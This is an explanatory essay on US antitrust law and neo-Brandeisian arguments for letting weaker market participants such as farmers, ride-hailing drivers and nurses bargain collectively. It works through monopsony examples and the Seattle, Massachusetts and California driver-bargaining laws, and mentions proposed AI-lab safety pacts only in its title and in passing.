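# Neo-Brandeisian support for collective action by weaker market participants, and what it implies for safety pacts among AI labs

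## What antitrust forbids, whom it already excuses, and who wants to excuse more

Antitrust law prohibits suppressing competition, whether rivals do it by agreement or one company does it by monopolizing a market. The first section of the main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements in restraint of trade, and competitors who agree on a price can go to prison under it. Congress has excused some groups from the ban, including farmers who sell through cooperatives and workers who bargain through unions. The neo-Brandeisians, a movement of lawyers, scholars and advocates named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, want to excuse gig drivers, small firms, news publishers and others who face much stronger buyers. They also want courts to hold dominant companies strictly to the ban. Since September 2026, the movement has faced proposals that the leading AI companies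 agree among themselves to slow down for safety, an unfamiliar case for both positions.

### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 (*15 USC 1*) outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. Breaking it is a felony. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and a person can face a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

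Courts have long taken these words to mean undue restraint. Read literally, they would cover nearly every contract, since any contract restrains somebody. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) repeated the narrower reading in *NCAA v. Alston*, a suit by college athletes over the caps that the National Collegiate Athletic Association and its member schools put on their compensation. What counts as undue depends on the kind of agreement.

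Suppose two people in a small town each own a cab and charge $20 for the ride to the airport, then agree to charge $25. This is a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. Because it fixes a price, it falls under the per se rule, which makes it illegal "without inquiry into the harm it has actually caused", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Copperweld* (1984). A court will not ask whether $25 is a fair fare, whether the owners were losing money at $20, or whether any passenger paid more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, puts bid rigging and dividing up a market in the same class. The two owners would be dividing the market if one took the north side of town and the other the south.

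Now suppose they set their own fares but share a dispatcher, who sends whichever cab is nearer. This is still an agreement between competitors, and they may compete a little less because of it, but passengers wait less. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. If the plaintiff does, the owners must justify the agreement, in this case by pointing to the quicker service. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the owners could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

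A defendant who avoids the per se rule usually wins, because plaintiffs seldom prove substantial harm under the rule of reason. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court cited a brief that counted 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, and the plaintiff had failed to show such harm in 809 of them.

Courts sort agreements less mechanically than the cab example suggests. The NCAA did not contest that its members fixed athletes' compensation or that they held monopsony power, a buyer's power to push prices below the competitive level. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The NCAA then lost on its limits on education-related benefits, which were much stricter than it could justify. The justices added that courts should condemn a type of agreement automatically only after "considerable experience" with it. Parties to a new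 type of agreement can therefore argue for the rule of reason.

Under either test, defendants cannot justify a restraint by citing a good cause that has nothing to do with competition. The Court in *Alston* recalled two earlier attempts. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its restraint on price competition as a protection for public safety, and the Court called that defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In 1990 the Court ruled against criminal defense lawyers who had refused court appointments until the government paid more, holding that their social justifications did not make the boycott any less unlawful.

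Companies that want to cooperate within these limits have had little official guidance lately. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The FTC announced in February 2026 that the agencies were asking the public what a replacement should cover. They were still working on one in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

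### Two drivers and one company

If one of the cab owners buys the other out and hires the seller as a driver, the buyer can set the fare at $25 the next morning. Enforcers could challenge the purchase as a merger, but section 1 does not apply to the fare, because setting it no longer involves an agreement between competitors. The same would be true of a company with a million employed drivers.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the reasons in *Copperweld*. A jury had found that a steel-tube company and its wholly owned subsidiary conspired with each other to keep a new rival out of their market. The Court threw out the verdict, worth about $7.5 million after trebling, because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary share a single set of interests and so cannot conspire with each other. Section 1 covers agreements between separate entities, not "wholly unilateral" conduct. A single firm's conduct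 is covered only by section 2 of the Act, and only when it threatens to monopolize a market. The Court reasoned that Congress drew this line partly because hard competition by one firm can look much like restraint of trade, and policing single firms closely would discourage the competition the Act exists to encourage.

Ride-hailing companies are hard to place on either side of that line. Uber (2026) reported 9.7 million monthly drivers and couriers worldwide for the last quarter of 2025. It sets fares by algorithm but has long classified its drivers as independent contractors, whom the law treats as separate businesses. As separate businesses, the drivers would be competitors who all charge prices set by the same formula. *Uber's Efficiencies*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, concludes that the model would seem to be per se illegal as long as the drivers remain contractors.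 According to a summary by the labor law blog OnLabor, Uber responds that each driver makes a vertical agreement with Uber and none with any other driver.

Spencer Meyer, an Uber passenger, tested this in December 2015. He sued the company's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the company itself, apparently to get around the arbitration clause in Uber's terms. In March 2016 the federal judge Jed Rakoff let the case proceed, finding that the passengers had "plausibly alleged a conspiracy" to fix prices (Fortune, 2016). The dispute still went to arbitration, where Uber won, and a federal court upheld the win in 2020, according to *New York Federal Judge Upholds Arbitration Win for Uber in Price-Fixing Case* (2020), a notice from Paul, Weiss, the firm that represented Uber. Rakoff's ruling shows that the legal question is serious, but it decided only that the claim could go ahead. Uber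 has so far been able to keep setting fares for millions of contractors, while two of those contractors would have no defense if they agreed on a minimum fare. Much neo-Brandeisian writing starts from this contrast, which the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul explains through what she calls the firm exemption.

### The exemptions Congress has granted

The NCAA also argued in *Alston* that college sport deserved special treatment, and the justices replied that such requests should go to Congress. According to a Justice Department speech, Congress has passed about 30 statutes that exempt some conduct from antitrust law, narrow the law's reach or reduce its penalties.

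Farmers have one of the oldest. In the early twentieth century a great many of them each produced a small quantity of the same goods, and they sold to a few processors and shipped on railroads that often had no local rival. Two dairymen who agreed on a price for their milk risked prosecution, while the processor who bought from both could set its offer alone. The U.S. Congress, in the *Capper-Volstead Act* (1922), let farmers, planters, ranchers, dairymen and fruit and nut growers process and market their products jointly, with conditions meant to keep the association in the hands of people who farm:

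- It must operate for the mutual benefit of its members as producers.
- It must either give each member no more than one vote, however much stock the member owns, or pay dividends of no more than 8 percent a year. It may do both.
- It may not handle more goods from outsiders, by value, than from its own members.

The Act also protects buyers. If the Secretary of Agriculture has reason to believe that an association has restrained trade so much that a price is "unduly enhanced", the Secretary must serve a complaint and hold a hearing, and can then order the association to stop. A federal court enforces the order. But the Act does not define undue enhancement, and nobody asked the Agriculture Department to investigate a case of it until 1969.

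A 1921 House report answered the charge of favoritism by saying that the bill "aims to equalize existing privileges", since it gave farmers something that shareholders in an ordinary corporation already had. Section 6 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which exempts organized labor, rests on similar thinking. In *The Constitutional Role of Economic Coordination Rights*, Paul goes further and reads the debates over the Sherman Act itself as hostile to the trusts, the great industrial combinations of the time, and friendly to farmers and workers who combined. On that reading, the later exemptions restored what legislators had wanted in 1890.

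It would be hard to say the same of the rest of the list. According to *Overview of Exemptions and Defenses*, the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts the "business of insurance" to the extent that states regulate it, provided that insurers do not boycott, coerce or intimidate. The Webb-Pomerene Act covers associations of exporters, whatever their size. Professional sports leagues may sell their television rights as a package, and a separate statute covers joint operating agreements between newspapers. Some of these laws may have sound reasons. Insurers argue, for instance, that they need to pool data on losses to price risk. But insurers are not in the weak bargaining position of a dairy farmer with only one local creamery to sell to, and no single idea about bargaining power would explain both the insurers' exemption and the farmers'.

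The Antitrust Modernization Commission, a bipartisan body that reported to Congress in 2007, proposed a general standard for granting immunity. It said Congress should do so only on "compelling evidence" either that competition cannot achieve a social goal more important than consumer welfare or that a market failure requires regulation instead of competition (quoted in Business Insurance, 2007). Neither condition depends on whether the parties seeking immunity are weak. Four of the 12 commissioners wanted to repeal the exemptions for insurers, shipping lines and exporters outright (PropertyCasualty360, 2007).

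### The neo-Brandeisians

According to one of its leaders, the movement began with a small group of scholars, journalists, lawyers and organizers who thought American industry had become dangerously concentrated. *The New Brandeis Movement* (2018), by Lina Khan, describes it as a break with the Chicago School, the economists and lawyers whose ideas reshaped antitrust from the 1970s on. Khan had become known for a law review article on Amazon, and in 2021 President Biden made her chair of the FTC. The law professor Tim Wu joined Biden's National Economic Council. Sandeep Vaheesan, a lawyer at the Open Markets Institute in Washington, has written more than most on antitrust and workers. The institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group founded in 2020, do much of the movement's lobbying and legal drafting.

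Neo-Brandeisians mainly object to the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should condemn conduct only when it hurts consumers through higher prices or less output, choice, quality or innovation. They want the law to protect the structure of markets as well, so that opportunity and political power are widely spread. When weak sellers, such as people selling their work or crops, combine and win a better price, consumers may bear some of the cost. Under the consumer welfare standard, that cost counts against the sellers, and their stronger bargaining position does nothing to offset it.

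The orthodox position does protect sellers, though. Current law protects weak sellers from buyers who combine against them, and the athletes in *Alston* won as sellers of their own labor. But the law generally does not let weak sellers combine in response, and the movement wants to change that restriction.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Assessing the Impact of the Neo-Brandeisian Movement* (2025) accuses Khan and her allies of using antitrust to favor small competitors and labor unions at consumers' expense. The Chamber is a business lobby and its paper is partisan, but the paper is largely right about legislation. Congress did not rewrite the antitrust statutes during Biden's term, and courts still apply the consumer welfare standard, so the neo-Brandeisian view of who may coordinate is mostly an argument about what the law should become.

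Brandeis was more tolerant of cooperation among small firms than his reputation as a trustbuster suggests. Before joining the Court in 1916, he defended the right of independent manufacturers to fix the retail price of their branded goods, which he thought protected small shopkeepers from price-cutting chains. In 1918 he wrote the opinion in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States*, which upheld a grain exchange's limit on after-hours pricing and helped establish the rule of reason. Three years later, in *American Column & Lumber*, the majority condemned several hundred hardwood producers for exchanging detailed reports on prices and stocks. Brandeis dissented, arguing that scattered mills needed the information to compete sensibly and that, if the law denied it to them, they might merge into a trust, which would be far worse. He stressed, however, that the mills had shared information without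 agreeing on prices.

His successors have come close to a general rule that coordination is acceptable when it offsets greater power and suspect when it adds to that power. In comments to the Justice Department, the Open Markets Institute (2018) argued that Congress should repeal exemptions that help powerful industries enrich themselves, with the insurers' exemption as the clearest example. It wanted Congress to keep and extend those that let people without market power build countervailing power, meaning bargaining strength to match the other side's, and to give independent contractors the labor exemption.

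The sentence is easier to state than to apply, as an example from the institute's own comments shows. Dairy Farmers of America, formed by a merger of four regional cooperatives, controlled about a third of the country's milk supply by 2018. Farmers had sued over its exclusive dealings with the processor Dean Foods, saying these held down the price of raw milk. By their account, an exemption written to protect farmers from powerful buyers was protecting a powerful buyer. A group can apparently go from offsetting power to adding to it without any change in its legal status.

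Near the beginning of its comments, the institute also gives a looser version of the idea, contrasting exemptions that serve "powerful private entities" with those that promote "greater public ends". The two versions lead to the same result for dairymen and drivers, but they could lead to different results if very powerful companies wanted to coordinate for a public end. The institute does not address that case, although it does hold that immunities should come from Congress and not from the courts.

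## The theory: who is allowed to coordinate, and when joint bargaining does good

Sanjukta Paul, a law professor at the University of Michigan, sees the law's different treatment of the two cab owners and the single cab company as a policy choice that courts made and have seldom defended. She calls legal permission to set prices or plans jointly "coordination rights". *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (Paul 2020) argues that the main function of antitrust law is to allocate these rights, and that it could allocate them differently.

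### The firm exemption

Her main example is a local trucking market with five companies of twenty drivers each. Each company sets a single price for its drivers' work. The drivers at one company then leave, sell their services to the same customers, and agree on rates through a bargaining agent. Customers and rival companies still face twenty drivers acting together, with the same share of the market, so Paul sees no difference in the effect on anyone else. Yet the law allows the company's price and prohibits the drivers' price, without any inquiry in either case. Paul uses the term "firm exemption" for the law's permission of coordination inside one firm that it would forbid between separate firms.

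No statute contains those words, so Paul asks whether the exemption follows from some other body of law. Corporate law cannot be the source, because incorporating does not protect a group of competitors. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court held that football teams remained separate competitors even when they licensed their logos through a single corporation. In *Copperweld*, by contrast, the Court treated two corporations as one because one owned the other. Property law does not explain the exemption either, because on Paul's reading neither shareholders nor managers own a corporation, so their power over its prices cannot simply be an owner's right. Some economists describe the firm as a bundle of contracts, but that makes the exemption harder to explain, since a contract to fix prices is illegal between separate firms.

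Paul concludes that courts reward concentrated ownership and control. The *Copperweld* opinion treated a parent and its subsidiary as a single actor, comparing them to a team of horses under one driver. Twenty truckers who vote on their rates count as conspirators because no single person or company controls them all.

Since the 1970s, a company has also been able to direct businesses it does not own. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court stopped treating a manufacturer's territorial limits on its dealers as automatically illegal. Twenty years later, in *State Oil v. Khan*, it did the same for caps on dealers' prices. Paul and Steinbaum, in *Antitrust and the Reallocation of Economic Coordination Rights*, argue that these cases in effect extended the firm exemption down the supply chain without the duties that normally come with it. A platform that directs contractors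 gets much of an employer's control over its drivers but can avoid most of an employer's duties to follow wage laws, answer for drivers' accidents and bargain with their union.

Small operators have no comparable route. They can sell to a larger company or accept its terms, but if they want to stay independent, about the only tool they have is an agreement among themselves, which the law forbids. The FTC has brought cases against associations of music teachers, skating coaches and church organists.

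Paul also wants to show that the law could have developed differently. In *Appalachian Coals* (1933), the Supreme Court allowed competing coal producers to sell through a common agency. The Court said that permitting a business to grow while condemning independent producers who combine their sales drew "an artificial distinction". Paul would like to revive the decision, but it only weakly supports a general rule because the Court decided it in the depths of the Depression and returned to strict condemnation in 1940. Her fellow neo-Brandeisian Sandeep Vaheesan describes the episode as a brief exception.

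### Bork's defense, and the replies to it

The best-known defense of the firm exemption comes from Robert Bork, whose *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) did more than any other book to bring Chicago School ideas into the courts. Bork conceded that mergers end rivalry more thoroughly and permanently than cartels do. He defended treating them differently, arguing that a merged company can cut its costs and pass the savings on to consumers, while an ordinary price-fixing ring saves nothing and only raises the price.

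Paul replies that Bork's argument depends on two meanings of "efficiency". Critics of unions and cartels appeal to allocative efficiency, meaning that resources go to their most valued use, as economists say they do under competitive prices. Defenders of large firms appeal to productive efficiency, which means making something at lower cost. Whether large firms do produce at lower cost is an empirical question, and the answer should vary by industry. Large firms may well make steel at lower cost, but it is harder to see where the savings come from when the product is a person's driving and the driver owns the car.

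She adds that even if firms usually have lower costs than associations, that would not justify making associations a crime. Governments rarely outlaw the second-best way of doing something, and a banned association cannot show what it could save. She suggests that a truckers' group, if permitted, might eventually invest in cleaner trucks.

Bork's factual premise has not held up well. *Privileging Consolidation and Proscribing Cooperation* (Vaheesan 2020) collects studies of completed mergers. A review by the economist John Kwoka found that many of the mergers the federal agencies allowed led to higher prices and lower output. A study of manufacturing found that mergers generally raised markups and rarely improved productivity. Vaheesan also notes that the Justice Department let AT&T buy DirecTV in 2015, then sued in 2016 over information the two companies had exchanged before the merger,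 while negotiating with a Los Angeles sports channel. By the time of the suit, they were one company and could share information freely. In 2016 the department filed 39 criminal cartel complaints, challenged or remedied 15 mergers, and sued no monopolists.

These findings weaken the presumption in favor of mergers, but they do not show that associations of small sellers cut costs, and Paul acknowledges that almost nobody has compared the two. Her trucking example also leaves out how much easier it is to fix prices than to merge. A merger takes money and lawyers, and enforcers can often review it in advance, while a price agreement can be made by phone and spread from twenty drivers to all hundred in the market within a week. This is some reason for the law to treat agreements more harshly than mergers, though perhaps not as harshly as it does.

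The most radical of Paul's three proposals would address this difficulty. Courts would condemn a cartel only if they would also break up, or refuse to allow, a single firm of similar size and market share. Twenty truckers out of a hundred could then agree on rates, but all hundred probably could not. Her milder proposals are an exemption for businesses below a set level of assets and revenue, modeled on the farmers' exemption, and a wider range of defenses for trade associations, including that they were preventing price wars that force everyone to sell below cost.

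### Coordination without an agreement

Nathan Tankus and Luke Herrine, who build on Paul's work, go further and deny that a market without coordination has ever existed. Their paper, *Competition Law as Collective Bargaining Law*, begins with commodity exchanges, which textbooks often treat as close to perfect competition. An exchange sets the trading hours, buys from every seller and sells to every buyer, and halts trading when prices move too fast. They argue that courts would consider such rules anticompetitive if rivals imposed them on their own.

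Their more telling example is price leadership. In *United States v. International Harvester* (1927), the Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in competitors customarily following the prices of a dominant maker of harvesting machines, because each competitor had made its own decision. Tankus and Herrine call this the price leadership exemption. It helps only in markets with a firm large enough to lead. Three airlines can move their fares together by watching one another, but ten thousand drivers would have to talk to one another to do the same, and that would turn their parallel pricing into a conspiracy.

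The two authors conclude that breaking up one form of coordination usually produces another, often a wave of mergers, and that unions are one more way of governing a market. Their argument about price leadership is persuasive, but they use the word "coordination" very broadly, applying it both to an exchange's closing time and to an agreed price. They also reject the competitive price as a benchmark without settling what should replace it, which makes it hard to tell when a bargained price is too high.

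### Three principles that the theory could support

Neo-Brandeisians draw on at least three different principles when they defend joint action by weaker parties, and do not always separate them.

The oldest principle is that people may combine to offset the superior power of those they deal with. Phillips (2023) traces it to the institutionalist economists of the Progressive Era, who presented unions as a necessary counterpart to the growing power of industrial firms. Brandeis drew on their work when he argued that antitrust law should exempt some labor activity. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith later called this "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952). Because the principle depends on relative strength, drivers could bargain jointly with Uber but could not agree on what to charge households, which have no power to offset.

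A different principle is that the law should disperse power widely. Vaheesan wants antitrust to "redistribute power downward", with tight limits on mergers among larger companies and freedom to organize for workers, professionals and small firms. Paul and Steinbaum recommend an exemption for all small players. Under this principle, absolute size matters more than relative power. Piano teachers could set common rates even though the parents who hire them have no more power than they do. A large hospital chain could not join with its rivals to bargain with an even larger insurer, although the principle of offsetting power might allow it.

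Paul's own argument points toward public accountability. She reasons that if only the law can grant coordination rights, they are a public resource, and the public should get something in return. American law already applies similar reasoning to state-action immunity, which protects private coordination only when a state has clearly authorized it and actively supervises it. Paul would extend that reasoning to coordination inside firms. The principle does not require the coordinating parties to be weak, so it could in theory cover an agreement among very large companies, for instance to restrict output that harms outsiders.

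The economic case for joint bargaining mostly supports the principle of offsetting power. In *The Allocation of Economic Coordination Rights*, a shorter statement of her view, Paul says her argument is distinct from the claim that employers have monopsony power. It would stand even if every employer paid competitive wages. But people who don't share her view of fairness will probably want to know whether joint bargaining makes anyone better off, and whom it makes worse off.

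### Joint bargaining against a single buyer

Economists long assumed that joint bargaining could help workers only by reducing employment. According to Alexander (2023), antitrust paid little attention to harm to workers partly because scholars thought of unions as legal cartels and commonly assumed that employers competed fully for labor. If employers do compete fully, the wage already equals what the last worker hired is worth to them, so a higher wage makes that worker unprofitable. It need not do so when employers have monopsony power.

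Suppose a town's only hospital is also its only employer of nurses. Some nurses will work for little more than $10 an hour and others need more, so the hourly wage required to attract L nurses is w = 10 + 0.1L dollars. The hospital assigns its first nurses to the most valuable work, so each additional nurse is worth a little less to it, and the Lth nurse is worth 40 − 0.1L dollars an hour. If many hospitals competed for these nurses, hiring would continue until the wage equaled the value of the last nurse hired, at 150 nurses and a wage of $25.

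The lone hospital stops hiring at 100 nurses and pays them $20 an hour. To hire one more, it would have to offer $20.10, and since it pays everyone the same, the other 100 would each get the extra 10 cents too. The new nurse would therefore cost $30.10 an hour and bring in only $29.90. The hospital leaves the job unfilled, although the nurse would have taken it for about $10 an hour less than the work is worth.

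Now suppose the nurses bargain together and settle on a wage of $25. Hiring one more nurse now costs the hospital only $25, because it doesn't raise anyone else's pay. The hospital hires until the last nurse is worth exactly $25 to it, which happens at 150 nurses. Joint bargaining has raised both the wage and employment. The table shows employment at other wages. The number hired is the smaller of the number of nurses willing to work and the number the hospital wants.

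| Bargained wage | Nurses willing to work | Nurses the hospital wants | Nurses hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| $22 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| $25 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| $28 | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| $30 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $35 | 250 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the wage from $20 to $25 increases the nurses' combined gain, meaning their pay above the least they would have accepted, from $500 to $1,125 an hour. The hospital's surplus over its wage bill falls from $1,500 to $1,125. Together they gain $250 an hour because the hospital employs 50 more nurses. Patients probably gain too, because more nurses provide more care. The American Antitrust Institute (2018), a research and advocacy group that favors strong enforcement, also argues that buyer power harms consumers even though it lowers the buyer's own costs.

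Bargaining may not stop at $25, though. If the nurses could dictate the wage and wanted the largest combined gain for themselves, they would choose $30. The hospital would then hire 100 nurses, as it did before they organized, and the extra $250 would be lost. At any wage above $30, it would hire fewer than 100. The hospital and the nurses could avoid this by bargaining over the number of jobs as well as the wage, since they would have more to divide at 150 nurses than at 100.

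Sellers who combine against unorganized buyers have no such middle range. Suppose many small firms make a product for $20 a unit and sell it to thousands of households, whose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is price and Q is units sold. Competition holds the price at $20, and households buy 80 units. If the firms form a cartel, they will cut output until the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, equals its $20 cost, so they sell 40 units at $60 each. The cartel earns $1,600 and the households lose $2,400, however small the individual firms are. No buyer was holding the price down to begin with, so the agreement had no harm to correct.

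Hemphill and Rose, in *Mergers that Harm Sellers*, distinguish classical monopsony from bargaining leverage, which the nurse example does not capture. A monopsonist pushes the price down by buying less. A buyer with leverage gets a better price because it can more easily walk away from the deal, and it may buy just as much as before. Joint bargaining against such a buyer mainly moves money from the buyer to the sellers. That may be a good reason to allow it if the sellers are poor, but it is no reason to expect more jobs or output.

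### What happens when both sides have power

Employers seem to have the kind of power that the nurse example assumes. The US Treasury Department estimated in 2022 that this power lowers wages by about 20 percent, the same as the drop from $25 to $20 in the example. Vaheesan cites research by José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum, who found that many local labor markets are highly concentrated and that pay is lower in them. He also cites Nathan Wilmers, who linked about a tenth of the stagnation in American wages since the 1970s to growing concentration among retailers, which squeeze their suppliers. These studies establish that there is power to offset, but they do not test whether organizing offsets it.

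Hospital mergers provide a better test. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) compared pay in areas where American hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with pay elsewhere. Four years after mergers that greatly increased concentration, wages were 6.8 percent lower for nurses and pharmacy workers than they otherwise would have been, and 4 percent lower for skilled staff outside medicine. Workers without specialized skills, who could easily find jobs in other industries, showed no clear loss. The slowdown in wage growth was smaller where unions were strong. Dodini and colleagues (2021) similarly found that high unionization reduces the effect of employer concentration on earnings. Strongly unionized areas differ from others in many ways, so neither comparison shows how much of the protection came from the unions themselves.

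Unions bargain over much besides pay, so minimum wages offer an easier test of the prediction that a higher wage can increase hiring. Like a union wage, a minimum wage stops the employer from lowering everyone's pay by hiring fewer people. *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Huet-Vaughn, Marinescu and colleagues, 2019) studied increases in the minimum wage across local markets for low-wage retail jobs. Employment fell where many employers competed for workers. The loss shrank as concentration rose, and in the most concentrated markets employment appeared to grow. These results are close to what we would expect from the nurse example, and they suggest that forcing up wages where employers already compete reduces employment.

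Health insurance shows what happens to consumers when two large organizations bargain. Hospitals with no local rival charge about 12 percent more than those in markets with four or more competitors, according to a study of private insurance that Vaheesan cites. Large insurers can negotiate lower prices. *Hospital Prices and Market Structure in the Hospital and Insurance Industries* (Moriya, Vogt and Gaynor, 2010) estimates that a merger between two of five equally sized insurers would lower hospital prices by 6.7 percent, based on three years of prices paid on behalf of more than 11 million privately insured Americans.

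Insurers' countervailing power lowered hospital prices, but the people buying insurance still paid more. A more concentrated insurance market has less reason to pass savings on. *Paying a Premium on Your Premium?* (Dafny, Duggan and Ramanarayanan, 2012) used the 1999 merger of Aetna and Prudential's health business, which raised concentration much more in some cities than in others, to estimate the effect of consolidation. It estimated that the consolidation of insurers between 1998 and 2006 raised employers' premiums by about 7 percent. Doctors' earnings fell relative to those of other health workers.

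### Objections and replies

The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2020) bases its main objection on results of this kind. It calls countervailing power "a cure worse than the disease", arguing that when both sides of a bargain have market power, they share an incentive to exclude rivals and charge consumers monopoly prices.

Adding one retailer to the cartel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the small producers compete and sell to the retailer at $20. Households can buy only from the retailer, so it charges them the monopoly price of $60 and sells 40 units. If the producers combine and set the wholesale price that earns them the most, they will charge the retailer $60. The retailer will add its own margin, and households will pay $80 for only 20 units. The producers and the retailer would both do better to sell 40 units at $60 and split the $1,600 profit, but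 that would only return households to the price they paid before the producers combined.

The retailer's power, unlike the hospital's, lies in what it sells, so combining against it creates no extra output. The objection to joint bargaining is therefore strong when the company dominates its customers but weak when it underpays its suppliers by buying too little, and many companies do both. Neo-Brandeisians can also reply that consumer prices should not be the only test, and that moving money from a dominant retailer to struggling producers has value in itself. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, has warned that giving up low prices as a central goal will hurt consumers. Better data will not settle this part of the dispute because it is about values.

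A second group of critics accepts that buyers have too much power but proposes to attack that power directly. In *Worker Welfare and Antitrust*, Hovenkamp (2023) describes how antitrust has turned from challenging workers' conduct to protecting workers from restraints that employers impose. Hemphill and Rose argue that enforcers can block a merger because it harms sellers, without showing harm to consumers. If enforcers stop a town's two hospitals from merging, for example, the nurses may not need to form a cartel.

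That is a good answer where there is a merger to stop or a conspiracy to prosecute, but often there is neither. A town may have one hospital because it is too small for two, and having market power is not in itself illegal. Hafiz (2025) adds that the new labor antitrust reaches harms to competition but misses others, such as the loss of workers' countervailing power and freedom of association. Manne, Albrecht and Auer (2024), who are skeptical of labor antitrust, say in *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement* that it is uncertain whether plaintiffs can prove and remedy monopsony under existing legal standards. They mean this as a caution against bringing such cases, and they want courts to count the effects on product markets as well. But if they are right, direct enforcement offers workers less than its supporters suppose.

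Some critics also see a contradiction in demanding both stricter antitrust law and more exemptions from it. Paul replies that the two demands conflict only if the purpose of antitrust is to promote competition everywhere. Magnuson (2026) also disputes the belief that antitrust has always had that purpose. Vaheesan reads the statutes as a limit on the power of trusts, which makes the exemptions for farmers and workers part of the same program. This removes the contradiction, but the movement still needs a clear account of who qualifies for an exemption.

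So far it has not given one. "Weak" could mean poor, small, or small relative to the other side, and a group often fits one of these meanings but not another. Doctors in independent practice earn far more than most of their patients, but they are small next to a national insurer, and the FTC has prosecuted them for bargaining together. Offsetting the insurer's power might justify letting them combine, even if patients paid more as a result. A limit on assets and revenue, as Paul suggests, would be easier to apply, and Australia already has a version of one. But it would test each member separately, and a thousand small members can together form a very large seller.

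Vaheesan would not let even small firms collude to hold down their workers' wages, so permission to combine would apply only against stronger parties. Paul would add public oversight, which could catch a group that had grown too strong or, in the nurse example, a wage above $30. But oversight works only if somebody uses it, and for decades nobody used it against the farm cooperatives.

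## Ride-hailing drivers: Seattle, Massachusetts and California

Few groups fit the neo-Brandeisian case for joint bargaining as well as Uber and Lyft drivers. They sell their work to one or two large companies that set the terms, and as independent contractors they cannot count on the labor exemption that protects unions from antitrust law. Cities and states have tried to help them through state-action immunity, which protects coordination from antitrust law when a state authorizes and supervises it. Seattle tried this in 2015 and lost in court. Massachusetts and California later passed laws that seem designed to meet the court's objections. By late 2026 each state had a certified drivers' union, but neither union had a contract.

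### Seattle's ordinance and the Chamber's lawsuit

Seattle's ordinance applied only to drivers who were independent contractors. It required Uber, Lyft and the taxi associations to bargain with a drivers' representative over contract terms, including how much the companies paid drivers or kept for themselves. No American city or state had passed such a law before, according to OnLabor's *Ninth Circuit Puts the Brakes on Uber Unionization*. The city reasoned that drivers with more stable working conditions would provide safer and more reliable rides.

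The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and an Uber subsidiary sued the city. They argued that the drivers were competing businesses, that joint bargaining over their pay was price fixing, and that a city could not permit what section 1 prohibits. Seattle relied on *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop a state from restraining competition as an act of government. A city has no such power of its own, so Seattle had to show that Washington State had given it permission.

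Washington law let cities license for-hire vehicles and regulate their fares, routes and safety. The legislature also stated in the law that it wanted cities to be able to do this without federal antitrust liability. In 2017 federal judge Robert Lasnik called Seattle's use of these powers "novel" but found the state's permission broad enough to cover it, and dismissed the antitrust claim. The Chamber appealed and won an injunction that September.

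In November 2017 the Justice Department and the FTC took the Chamber's side. In their *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the agencies called joint fee-setting by contractors a per se violation unless state-action immunity applied. They distinguished the market in which passengers buy rides from the market in which companies hire drivers. Every power on Washington's list concerned the service passengers receive, not what companies pay drivers. The agencies compared the case to *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), in which a state commission's authority over electricity rates did not protect a utility's restraint of trade in light bulbs. They took no position on whether the drivers were employees.

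In May 2018 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled unanimously against the city. According to Jones Day (2020), the law firm that represented the Chamber, the court held that Seattle met neither of the two requirements for immunity:

- **Clear authorization.** The state must have meant to replace competition in the particular market at issue. The legislature does not have to spell out every effect, but the restraint must be an ordinary result of the power it granted. The court found that Washington's legislature had not contemplated bargaining over drivers' pay when it let cities regulate taxis.
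- **Active supervision.** When private parties set the price, the state must review what they do, so that the result reflects public policy and not just a private bargain. Washington State would have had no part in reviewing the drivers' contracts. Seattle's own officials would have done that.

The ruling on supervision was the easier of the two to dispute. A city that restrains competition directly does not need state supervision, and the federal agencies had declined to say whether Seattle's plan needed it. The panel decided it did, because the drivers and companies would set the payments themselves. In a 2018 brief, 14 states and Washington, D.C. urged the court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had misapplied both requirements, but the ruling stood.

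The panel rejected the Chamber's other main argument, that federal labor law barred the ordinance, and did not strike the ordinance down. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, the city could still try to show that the bargaining was consistent with ordinary antitrust principles. That would be hard, given how harshly courts treat competitors who agree on a price. No drivers ever won a contract under the ordinance. In 2020 Seattle itself set a minimum rate of pay for drivers, which required no agreement among them.

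### Two state laws that avoid Seattle's mistakes

OnLabor noted at the time that the ruling still left states a way to let drivers bargain collectively. A state can explicitly authorize the bargaining and have its own officials review the result. Massachusetts voters did this in November 2024 by approving Question 3, a ballot measure. California's legislature followed with AB 1340, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025.

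The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) appears to respond to the Ninth Circuit. Legislators declared that the economic benefit of negotiated agreements "outweighs the anticompetitive effect", and that they intended state-action immunity to cover the bargaining. The Public Employment Relations Board, a state agency that had until then dealt mainly with public workers' unions, reviews the agreements. In Massachusetts, the labor secretary reviews them.

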